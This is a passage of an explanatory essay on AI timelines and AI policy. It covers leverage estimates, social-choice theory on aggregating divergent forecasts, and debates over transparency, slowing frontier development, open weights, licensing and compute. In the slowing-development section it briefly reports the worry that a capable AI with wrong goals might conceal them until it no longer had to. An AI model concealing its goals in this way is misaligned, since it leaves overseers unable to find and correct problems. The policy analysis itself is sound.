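People similarly disagree about how to divide work between preparing for early AI and preparing for late AI. In his Forethought essay, Ord argues for hedging, by which he means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone further and be betting on early arrival.

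Ord therefore also defends work that takes years to pay off, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect. Since he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, Ord guesses that it will still be their best option about half the time after they consider them.

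One complication he acknowledges is that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so work done now may achieve more. Leverage is the term for how much a given effort would achieve if a particular timeline turned out to be correct. A post on the blog Multiplier, drawing on arguments from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives two reasons for expecting more leverage on short timelines. Fewer people would have had time to start working on the problem, and those working on it would know more about which companies, techniques and politicians mattered.

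The post's example is someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. The table shows Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI might happen, and how the author weights each period for leverage.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage weight | Share after weighting |
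|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the weights, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. The weights triple the 15 to 45, which raises the score for starting immediately to 90 and leaves the degree at 63, so the decision changes even though the forecast is the same.

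The author admits that the weights may be totally wrong, since they come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. But starting immediately would still be the better choice if the weight for the years before 2029 were lowered from 3 to anything above 1.2. The conclusion depends more on how much the degree helps, because a degree that more than doubled the person's effectiveness would still be worthwhile. The 44% combines beliefs about timing with beliefs about influence, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

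Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) replies that longer timelines also have advantages, because money and the number of researchers can grow and people have more time to work out what to do. Leverage also depends on the kind of work. The note tentatively recommends that experienced people who can start immediately on preventing an AI takeover focus on short timelines, and that funders with the same goal focus on scenarios where AI research is fully automated around 2035. For work on making the future better if no takeover happens, it favours focusing on timelines of ten years or more.

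A group can prepare for more than one timeline. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends developing "anytime" protections, which companies can use whenever they are needed, alongside basic research that might take many years. People can also specialise, some working on the protections and others on the research. Forethought says that work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer, but that some work for long timelines has to start now.

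Even people who work closely together can disagree about leverage. The note gives separate estimates by Mia and Will of how valuable the future would be if AI didn't take over. On a scale where the best outcome is 1, Mia gives 0.27 if AI research is fully automated by 2035, and Will gives 0.068. Their choice of timeline depends on how each person's value for 2035 compares with their own value for 2027, so this fourfold difference doesn't affect it. For Mia, the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and for Will, 1.54 times as much.

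Suppose someone thinks the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely, and could reduce the risk of takeover by 40% more in the 2027 one. They should focus on 2027 if they accept Mia's figures and on 2035 if they accept Will's. Mia and Will warn that they could easily have put the short timeline first if they had used a slightly different model or made their estimates on another day.

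## Objective and subjective uncertainty in collective choice

Forecasters A and B both prefer partial preparation to waiting, although in this illustration A gives a fast takeoff a 60% probability and B gives it 5%. By the Pareto principle, a group should prefer one plan to another if every member does, so A and B together should prepare. But economists have known since the 1970s that unanimous support can be a poor guide when people disagree about probabilities.

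*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades. In the first, Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, and Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples. Each has one apple and one banana, so Alice trades her banana for Bob's apple and both are better off. In the second, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann gives this a probability of 2/3, and Bill gives it 1/3. The same equations describe both trades. But Alice and Bob differ only in their tastes, which can't be wrong, while Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil.

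Uncertainty is objective when known chances or frequencies fix the probabilities, so that all informed people share them, as with a fair coin. If everyone accepts a gamble at such odds, they have all calculated their expected gains from the correct probabilities, and they differ only in what they value. Subjective uncertainty depends on judgement, so informed people can give different probabilities. Ann and Bill, for example, each expect to end up with $1.33, which together is more than the $2 available, so their expectations cannot both be correct.

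### Harsanyi's theorem for agreed probabilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members agree on the odds. It uses the idea of utility, a number for how good an outcome is for someone. Suppose that every member ranks gambles by expected utility, using the same probabilities, and that the group does so too. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

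group utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + a constant

We can see why by describing each gamble as a list of the members' expected utilities. If two gambles have the same list, every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be as well. The group's valuation therefore depends only on the list. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each member's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two, and the group's value is also the average of its values for the two. A rule that turns lists into group values and always preserves these averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant. If the group also prefers any change that helps one member and harms nobody, all the weights are positive.

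*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led later economists to supply several other proofs. Economists and philosophers still argue about whether the weighted sum measures total welfare, but the theorem explains why unanimity is informative here. If every member expects to gain at the agreed odds, any weighted sum of their expected utilities rises too. For example, suppose a plan gives one person +6 if a fair coin lands heads and −2 if tails, and gives another the reverse. Each expects +2, and together they gain 4 whichever way the coin lands.

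### Why the theorem fails when forecasts differ

In Harsanyi's theorem, people may disagree about what they want but not about what will happen. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, allowed both kinds of disagreement. In their model, a group combines its members' forecasts into one forecast and their values into one set of values, then picks the plan with the highest expected utility. The group's forecast had to match its members' whenever they all agreed, and the group could never pick a plan if every member preferred the same alternative. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that the only procedures that always meet these requirements are dictatorial, meaning that one particular member supplies the group's probabilities.

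The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved a related impossibility result in 1995. A group can be as rational as its members and respect all their unanimous preferences only if the members' probabilities or their utilities are closely related.

We can illustrate the reasoning by assuming, for now, that A and B have separate interests. The usual Pareto principle also covers plans that one member prefers and the others don't mind.

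1. One plan affects only A, who gains 1 if takeoff is fast and loses 1 if it is slow. At 60%, A expects to gain 0.2, and B doesn't mind. The group should therefore accept, which makes sense only if it thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than a slow one.
2. Another plan affects only B, who gains 1 if takeoff is slow and loses 1 if it is fast. At 5%, B expects to gain 0.9, and A doesn't mind. The group should accept this too, which makes sense only if it thinks a slow takeoff is more likely.
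3. No single forecast can satisfy both requirements. Varying the stakes shows that the group would need a probability of exactly 60% for plans that affect only A and exactly 5% for plans that affect only B.

The group can avoid this problem by ignoring one person's interests, not adopting a single forecast for the group, or sometimes overruling its members when they agree. Most economists who have since worked on the problem have chosen the third option and tried to say when it is justified.

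There is no contradiction if A and B have the same values, because then no plan affects only one of them. The group can follow all their agreements by averaging their probabilities. If the group uses 32.5%, for instance, every plan's expected payoff is halfway between A's figure and B's.

### Agreement built on two disagreements

Suppose a plan gives person 1 +10 if takeoff is fast and −10 if it is slow, gives person 2 the reverse, and subtracts 1 from each person's payoff either way. Person 1 thinks a fast takeoff is 80% likely, and person 2 thinks it is 20% likely.

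| | If fast | If slow | Own probability of fast | Own expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +9 | −11 | 80% | +5 |
| Person 2 | −11 | +9 | 20% | +5 |
| Together | −2 | −2 | | +10 |

Both people support the plan, but together they lose 2 whatever happens. If they agreed on a probability p, person 1 would expect 20p − 11 and person 2 would expect 9 − 20p. These add up to −2 for any p, so at least one of them would expect to lose. Economists judge a plan *ex ante* by what people expect beforehand and *ex post* by how they fare in each outcome.

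Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. The two people disagree about the forecast and about which outcome they want, and these disagreements offset each other, so both favor the same choice. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. If winning is worth 1 to each and dying is worth −5, each must believe that he has more than a 5 in 6 chance of winning. Collective rules can attract the same kind of support. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), people for and against an amendment all support a two-thirds voting rule, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it.

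In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2016) imagine a government that wants to build a toll bridge between a rich, unspoilt island and a poor, industrial mainland. The islanders want to use the mainland's services without attracting crowds, and they expect most of the traffic to leave the island. The mainlanders want to visit the island, and they expect most of the traffic to go there. Both communities therefore support the bridge. Mongin and Pivato argue that people's judgements matter to society because of the reasons behind them, and the two communities disagree about every reason for supporting the bridge.

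This shows that a government can't justify the bridge merely by pointing out that everybody wants it. The bridge may still be a good idea, and persons 1 and 2 may still be entitled to bet with their own money.

### Following agreement only when people share the probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2004 that a group should follow its members' unanimous preference between plans only when they agree on the probabilities of the events that determine the outcomes. This restricted Pareto condition does not apply to the bet between persons 1 and 2, who assign different probabilities to the event that decides it. The condition still requires the group's utility to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities to be a weighted combination of theirs.

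The second result is surprising because its condition covers only events on which people already agree. The proof starts with an event to which everyone gives a 50% chance. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must also be indifferent and give the event a 50% chance. The rest of the proof extends this to events on which people disagree. The weights add up to one, but ruling out negative weights, or a dictator with all the weight, requires further conditions. If persons 1 and 2 had equal weights, the group would give fast takeoff a 50% chance and reject their plan.

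*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) derives the same kind of combination from a different restricted condition. However, Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) shows that a group that must also update its beliefs by Bayes' rule has to combine probabilities geometrically, while still adding up values.

Mongin and Pivato object that people may agree on a probability only because each lacks the other's information. They call this complementary ignorance, and their example can be adapted to AI. Suppose that continuing AI development is dangerous only if AI has acquired good research judgement and no longer needs more computing power to improve. At first, Alice and Bob both give a 49% chance to the first condition alone, 49% to the second alone, and 2% to both. Alice then learns privately that AI has good judgement, and Bob learns privately that it no longer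 needs more computing power.

| | Judgement only | Both (danger) | No bottleneck only |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Alice, after her discovery | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Bob, after his discovery | 0% | 4% | 96% |

Alice's and Bob's two discoveries together make the danger certain, but both of them now put the risk at 4%. Because they also have the same values and both want to carry on, the restricted condition requires the group to carry on. Any average of their probabilities is also 4%.

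Defenders of the condition might reply that it applies only to priors. Mongin and Pivato answer that any real person's probabilities reflect some information, so what counts as a prior is a matter of convention. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, add that anyone who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the condition could already work out their private information. This is true of Alice and Bob, because each rules out a possibility, but much less true of AI forecasters, who rarely rule anything out and whose evidence is hard to infer from their numbers.

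### One belief that would justify the plan to everyone

The restricted Pareto condition also fails to support good plans merely because people give them different odds. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She gives it a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, an investor, gives it only 30% but will put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to come out ahead at any probability above one in six. Agnes risks nothing, so both would accept the deal even if they agreed on his 30% or her 90%.

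Under the 2013 proposal, one plan is therefore better than another, in the "no-betting Pareto" sense, if everyone the change affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if there is at least one belief that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared it. The start-up meets both conditions. The bet between persons 1 and 2 fails the second condition, because no value of p makes both 20p − 11 and 9 − 20p positive.

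Gilboa and colleagues prove that the second requirement is equivalent to a test that uses only payoffs. For every way of weighting the people involved, there must be some future in which the plan raises their weighted total payoff. With equal weights, the total for persons 1 and 2 falls in both futures, so the plan fails the test. A regulator who knows the payoffs could therefore run the test without knowing what anyone believes.

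The shared belief doesn't have to lie between the members' actual beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues reason that if people disagree, some of them are wrong, and then all of them might be. They acknowledge that this makes the test easy to pass. Suppose someone adds a third future in which the bet brings persons 1 and 2 endless bliss. Both consider this future impossible, but both would accept the bet if they were sure of it, so the bet now passes. This weakness would matter a great deal for AI. People regularly discuss AI futures that are almost infinitely good or bad, so whoever draws up the list of futures could make nearly any popular plan pass.

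The test is also permissive in more ordinary cases. Suppose partial preparation gives A +7 in a fast takeoff and −0.3 in a slow one, but B is now a contractor who would earn 1 from the work if takeoff is slow and face claims of 10 if it is fast. A expects to gain 4.1 and B expects to gain 0.45. The plan passes because both would gain at B's 5% probability of a fast takeoff. But at A's 60%, B would lose 5.6, more than A would gain, so A would be supporting a plan that A expects to do more harm than good.

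Stricter versions exclude this. The economists Shiri Alon and Gabrielle Gayer ask the group to follow its members only if each member, using their own probabilities, expects the plan to benefit *everyone*. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong require a weighted sum of people's welfare to rise under every member's belief. With equal weights, the contractor example fails this test too, because the sum falls by about 1.5 at A's probability. These versions are better suited to public policy, where the people who bear the losses often have no say in the plan. But Mongin and Pivato show that Alon and Gayer's condition would still let Alice and Bob carry on, and that no-betting Pareto has the same weakness.

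### Separating forecasts from values

Mongin and Pivato separate two sources of uncertainty. In their model, a complete description of the future has a subjective part, such as whether takeoff is fast, and an objective part, such as the result of a lottery. The group follows unanimity only when nothing is uncertain, or when the subjective part is fixed and only the objective part is uncertain.

Given some standard assumptions about rational choice, everyone then has the same probabilities for the objective part, and the group's utility is again a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But the group's probabilities for the subjective part need not be related to the members'. If the group also had to follow unanimity about subjective uncertainty, every member would need to have the same probabilities as the group, and the earlier impossibility result would apply again.

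This avoids both the bet and the mistake about Alice and Bob, but it gives the group no guidance on what to believe. The theorem would allow a group containing A and B to give a fast takeoff a probability of 1%, below either member's figure, and then wait even though both want to prepare. Mongin and Pivato consider this freedom an advantage, since a group should try to infer people's evidence from their probabilities instead of averaging them mechanically, but it is an advantage only if somebody makes those inferences.

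Pivato and Tchouante keep the two tasks apart because how much weight each person's interests deserve is an ethical problem, while what the group should believe is a problem about evidence, so one theorem needn't solve both. They also find a kind of objective uncertainty that doesn't require anyone to agree about the world. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that people can disagree about how a roulette wheel works and still give almost the same probability to red. People with very different beliefs agree more closely on such probabilities as the divisions get finer. A and B may disagree by decades about when AI will automate all research, but both should give about a 50% chance to its happening in an even-numbered second.

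Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to plans that depend on such "almost-objective" events. That is enough to make the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities, without restricting the group's beliefs. The group's choices between these plans show how it weighs one person's interests against another's, even though nobody would base AI policy on whether a second is even-numbered.

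They handle beliefs with a second condition, which applies to plans that have the same two possible outcomes, when everyone prefers the same one. If each person has a single set of probabilities, the group's probabilities must then be a weighted average of theirs. This condition would still let Alice and Bob carry on, because their choice has only two possible outcomes, safety and danger, and they both prefer safety.

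### People who give a range instead of a number

The impossibility can arise even without the unrealistic assumption that people have exact probabilities. *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) models each person as having a set of probabilities. A person "unambiguously" prefers one plan to another if it is better under all of them. If the group follows unanimous preferences of this kind, its own set can contain only probabilities shared by every member whose interests it counts.

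Suppose again that A and B have separate interests. If A considers everything from 10% to 75% plausible and B everything from 1% to 15%, the group can respect both by using probabilities between 10% and 15%. If A's range started at 20%, the ranges would not overlap, and the group would have to ignore one of them. Humility about one's forecast can therefore allow a collective choice that exact forecasts would prevent.

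*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2026) shows how fragile this solution is. People with a range usually think that some numbers in it are more plausible than others. Nakamura allows for this and proves that the group must still ignore someone unless there is a probability distribution that everybody considers most plausible. If A and B shared a range from 5% to 60%, but A thought 31% the most plausible figure and B thought 30%, the group would again have to ignore one of them. The result assumes that people's interests differ enough for some choices to matter only to one of them, and that the group follows every unanimous preference. Ignoring somebody over a single percentage point would be absurd, which is a good reason to give up the second assumption.

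Sharing the same range of probabilities doesn't prevent spurious unanimity either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians consider a reform whose effects depend on which of two ways international affairs develop. Ann gains 30 in the first case and loses 70 in the second, and Bob's payoffs are the reverse. Both accept any probability from 20% to 80% for the first case. At 80%, Ann expects to gain 10, and at 20%, Bob does. So neither can say the status quo is at least as good as the reform, and a rule that respects their shared reluctance would stop the group from saying so. But the reform makes them 40 worse off in total in either case.

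The impossibility comes from uncertainty about facts, not from indecision itself. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) considers people who know the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. In that case, the same rule causes no impossibility and only requires the group to consider every combination of its members' possible tastes.

Caution can also produce spurious unanimity. Danan and colleagues imagine a country deciding whether to install an expensive defence for its fish stocks against warming seas. The technology sector wants to sell it, and the fishing industry wants it in case temperatures rise by four degrees. Even if both sectors accept the same range of forecasts, the fishing industry may favour the defence only because it judges plans by their worst case. It would change its mind if a neighbouring country promised access to safer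 waters. This is a further problem with worst-case rules such as maximin, because support for a plan may depend on what other protection people have.

Danan and colleagues' final remedy is for a group to follow unanimity only when its members value the relevant outcomes in the same way. The group may then use any set of probabilities within the span of its members' beliefs, even if those beliefs have no probabilities in common. Kurata and Nakamura add a condition to guard against the group picking whichever probabilities in that span are convenient. Suppose two people with the same values give an event probabilities of 60–80% and 20–30%. A group that kept only 80% would ignore the pair made up of the first person's 60% and the second's 30%. Under Kurata and Nakamura's condition, the group's set must also include a probability between those two.

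### Whether A and B's agreement is genuine

None of these economists discusses AI takeoff, so the implications for A and B are inferred from their conditions. The table applies the main conditions to the bet between persons 1 and 2, and to A and B's preference for partial preparation over waiting. A and B share the same values, as they did in the original payoff table.

| Condition | Bet between persons 1 and 2 | Partial preparation |
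|---|---|---|
| Full Pareto principle | Supported | Supported |
| Restricted Pareto | No direct verdict, but a group that averages equally rejects it | No direct verdict, but a group that averages prepares |
| No-betting Pareto | Not supported | Supported |
| Unanimity only about objective uncertainty | No verdict | No verdict until the group has its own probability |
| Unanimity only with shared values | Doesn't apply | Supported |

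A and B's agreement does well because it doesn't depend on their disagreement. Each would still prefer preparing after adopting the other's forecast. Person 1, however, would expect to lose 7 after adopting person 2's forecast. This suggests asking of any AI policy that both camps support whether each side would still want it if the other side's forecast were right.

Passing that test isn't quite enough. The philosophers Matthias Hild and Mathias Risse and the logician Richard Jeffrey argued in 2003 that what we call an outcome is usually another gamble. The +7 for partial preparation in a fast takeoff is an average over many ways it could go. A might arrive at 7 by expecting safety tests to work and extra security to be useless, while B expects the reverse. Their apparent agreement on payoffs would hide another disagreement about facts. If both are right about what would fail but wrong about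 what would work, preparation achieves nothing.

Complementary ignorance could also mislead A and B about takeoff itself. B's 5% is only just high enough to justify partial preparation. B may know that a chip shortage rules out the route to fast takeoff that A has in mind, while A may know that the only route B still worries about has failed. Their combined evidence would then favour waiting, although both want to prepare. It could equally justify *full* preparation, if each knows that the obstacle the other expects to prevent a fast takeoff has disappeared. A and B should therefore exchange their reasons before acting on their agreement.

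### Which parts of an AI forecast are close to objective

Agreeing on a probability doesn't make the uncertainty objective. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and concerned forecasters gave almost the same probability that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. If their figures had matched exactly, the restricted Pareto condition would have applied to the arrival of powerful AI just as it applies to a coin toss with known odds. But no frequencies determine that probability, and the two groups may have reached it from conflicting theories.

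Probabilities for takeoff speed are almost entirely subjective, because A and B have no past takeoffs to count. Pivato and Tchouante doubt that objective probabilities exist for one-off events such as a war or financial crisis in 2060, and the same doubt applies to takeoff speed. Forecasts of whether a measured trend will continue for a few more months are somewhat more objective, because forecasters can check how often similar trends have continued. But they still have to judge whether the past is a good guide while AI is changing how researchers work.

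The parts of this uncertainty that come closest to being objective are narrow. A laboratory can run the same AI system on the same task a thousand times and count how often it succeeds. In a randomised trial, the random assignment determines how likely a given difference between groups would be if AI had no effect. A and B have no good reason to disagree about these chances, but they can still disagree about what the results imply for takeoff.

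Governments can also create objective uncertainty through random selection. Suppose an AI company carries out 100 training runs, and inspectors choose 20 of them at random to examine in full. If ten runs broke the rules, the inspectors have about a 90% chance of examining at least one of them. If only two did, the chance is about 36%. A and B must accept these figures whatever they think about takeoff. They may still disagree about how many runs will break the rules, but for any given number they can compare inspection plans using known odds. If they both prefer the same plan for every number of violations, the group can adopt that plan without settling how many there will be.

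## Which AI policies the camps share and which divide them

Inspections would need support from people who disagree about takeoff, and some AI policies already have such support. In a November 2025 Asterisk essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, joined Narayanan and Kapoor in listing policies that both sides want.

Both camps think governments should require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should test models during and at the end of training. They favour stronger protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbour" for outside researchers who study AI safety. They also want governments to employ people who can evaluate AI and to organise defences that AI companies can't provide. They agree that nobody should let current AI run data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.

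The two sides have different reasons for wanting some of the same things.

| Shared policy | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment, or making AI act as people intend | Essential, because other ways of controlling AI will probably fail once it is superhuman | Helpful, alongside other ways of controlling AI |
| Keeping AI out of critical systems | Necessary now, but people might hand over some decisions once they have rigorous evidence that AI is safe | Controlling AI will remain a job for people |
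| Watching for a secret intelligence explosion | Automated AI research will probably cause one | A lack of real-world data will probably prevent one, but secret rapid progress would be dangerous |

The agreement is real despite these differences, because each side would still want most of the policies on the list if the other side's forecast were right. For example, an auditor who might catch a dangerous model before a fast takeoff might also catch an ordinary faulty one. But the two sides would probably divide a fixed research budget differently, since only one of them thinks everything depends on alignment.

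A larger group showed similar agreement at CSET's July 2025 workshop. Toner and colleagues report a broad consensus that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should start preparing now, though participants disagreed widely about how likely it is. But the discussions didn't produce strong policy recommendations. Participants generally wanted more transparency about AI research automation but didn't agree on whether the law should require it or whether the public should see the results.

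There are reasonable arguments for and against legally requiring AI companies to disclose this information. Some participants with government experience said that companies were already willing to share information informally. A legal duty might give company lawyers more say over what to disclose, and could lock in indicators that soon go out of date. Without one, though, companies can choose to release only what helps them attract investment. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, so an employee who reported a frightening but legal acceleration in AI progress might have no protection.

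The camps agree about transparency mainly when the proposal is modest or vague. Kokotajlo, for example, wants far more disclosure than most transparency laws would require. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that a model learns in training. Publishing that much research would help rival companies and countries catch up. Kokotajlo sees this as an advantage because it would spread power more widely, but people who want the United States to keep its lead would see it as a serious drawback.

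### Policies that depend on a timeline

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by whether they make sense only for particular AI timelines. They consider some investments sound whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different technology. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. Such investments build general abilities that are useful whichever kind of AI succeeds.

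Other policies rely on a forecast. Strict near-term safety requirements assume that powerful AI is coming soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes there will be time to react. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state these assumptions openly and review them as evidence arrives.

They also recommend different timing for different policies. Security measures should be based on what an AI system can do before its release, and should assume the shorter plausible timelines. Support for research and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on the labour market are visible, but governments need to build the programmes beforehand, since better unemployment insurance and portable benefits take years to legislate and set up.

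The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* applies a similar approach to Europe. Its recommendations include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay and using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. It also recommends special zones where companies can build data centres more easily, because Europe has only 5% of the world's computing power for AI.

A policy that suits every AGI date can still be a mistake. Data centres may be a good investment whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but someone who fears a fast takeoff may think that more computing power would make takeoff faster. Sarma and colleagues' classification handles uncertainty about timing much better than uncertainty about takeoff speed.

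They warn that many preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest timelines, so even the policies they call robust may fail. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July interview with Kokotajlo, report that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. On that forecast, an agency that took three years to become useful would probably start work too late.

### Slowing frontier development

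The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under this proposal, called Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries could check that it was doing so. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo argued that checking is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. He estimated that the equipment for checking would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

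Plan A would still allow very rapid change. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The AI Futures Project gives the plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it did, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Some people who share his fears want to go further. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting all work that advances the frontier of general AI, possibly for decades. A reader responding to the announcement of *AI 2040* thought Plan A too weak because researchers might still discover a much more efficient way for AI to learn, and limits on computing power would then provide much less protection.

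Narayanan and Kapoor oppose the whole approach. In a guide to their thesis on AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so policymakers should worry less about how fast companies develop it, even if AI starts to improve itself. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Kokotajlo wants time mainly because a capable AI with the wrong goals might conceal them until it no longer had to. In that case, developers couldn't rely on finding and fixing each problem as it appeared.

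Much of this split comes from A and B assigning different probabilities. If slowing down had the same illustrative payoffs as the costlier version of full preparation, and therefore the same 33% threshold, A would support it and B would oppose it, even though they agree about its effects.

But people who take the danger seriously can also oppose slowing down. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI, yet suggests that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their offensive abilities. Kokotajlo replies to this kind of concern that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. This disagreement is about what the policy would do, so better forecasts of takeoff wouldn't settle it.

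*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that Plan A has no clear procedure for deciding what the agreement forbids, even though it would let the United States and China each destroy the other's computing power if the agreement failed. Nothing warns of an AI takeoff as clearly as radar shows a nuclear missile launch. The critic compares this with relying on a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, to decide whether missiles are in the air. If A and B were on that panel, they might interpret the same jump in research speed in opposite ways, so their dispute about evidence could make the treaty less stable.

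### Restricting open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Plan A would ban publishing the weights of powerful models. The main argument for a ban is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after publication. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, today's most serious risks will eventually come from open models running on consumer hardware.

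Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), they argue that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction gains little time. They would use that time to strengthen society's defences, because the same abilities will become widely available anyway.

This argument depends partly on takeoff speed. Toner and colleagues point out that highly automated research could widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those available to the public. A few months also matter much more if AI advances several generations in that time. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could therefore accept Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of today's gap and still want a ban.

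Values divide people here too. The LessWrong critic wants open weights because they let people use AI on hardware they control, without a government or large company watching. Even people who never do this may benefit from having the option, much as widespread encryption makes it harder for a government to treat every user as a suspect. Leicht observes that many people find the likely government interventions almost as appalling as the risks.

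The AI Futures Project seems willing to compromise on the ban. Kokotajlo wrote in reply to the critic that Plan A "would still work OK" without it. In a further reply, the project accepted that terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually if there were no ban, but suggested that stronger defences might prevent the worst outcomes. The ban is therefore less central to the plan than limits on research speed.

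### Licensing

A licensing system would give officials ongoing authority over which models a company may release. The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary rules that keep some products off the market, though he doesn't specify licences. Plan A would also need national regulators who could forbid some kinds of training.

Narayanan and Kapoor's May essay gives three reasons for setting a high bar for such rules: the rules restrict activity before anyone has shown that it causes harm, they burden companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, and they often rely on emergency powers instead of ordinary legislation. Narayanan and Kapoor also challenge supporters to say where they would stop, asking whether they would require approval for each new model or restrict where AI researchers may travel.

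Their main historical example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself access to private messages, and investigated a programmer for releasing such software. After courts and officials reversed these restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows how a government can overestimate the danger of a useful technology, but it helps less in judging a danger that comes from the technology acting on its own.

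Disagreement about licensing comes from values as well as forecasts, because people differ over how much power to give governments in exchange for safety. Probabilities still matter, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out precaution entirely, and strong evidence of an approaching catastrophe could presumably meet their higher standard of justification.

### The race to build computing power

People who think automated AI research could be dangerous disagree about whether to build more computing power. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed 23 ways to prepare for such research. It recommends expanding the electricity supply, making data centres easier to build, and tightening controls on exports of AI chips and the equipment for making them. It argues that a larger lead would give the United States more time and more leverage in negotiations.

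Kokotajlo worries that computing power accumulated during a pause would make a later race more dangerous. If countries kept building data centres for several years and the agreement then collapsed, they might resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Plan A would therefore require data centres built after the agreement to be destroyed if it broke down. He would also limit the share of existing computing power that companies can use for research. One proposal would reserve 80% for customers and leave 20% for research and development.

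That limit should have some effect whichever side is right about compute bottlenecks, because AI researchers and their experiments both need chips. Whether it would make the world safer depends on what foreign rivals do, so the dispute about the effects of slowing down applies here too.

A and B could both support or both oppose a larger American lead. A might support it to gain time before a fast takeoff, or oppose it for fear of bringing the takeoff closer. B might want more data centres for ordinary economic growth, or consider them a poor investment. Narayanan and Kapoor call chip export controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can differ, but don't expect them to delay the spread of dangerous abilities for long.

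### Resilience and nonproliferation

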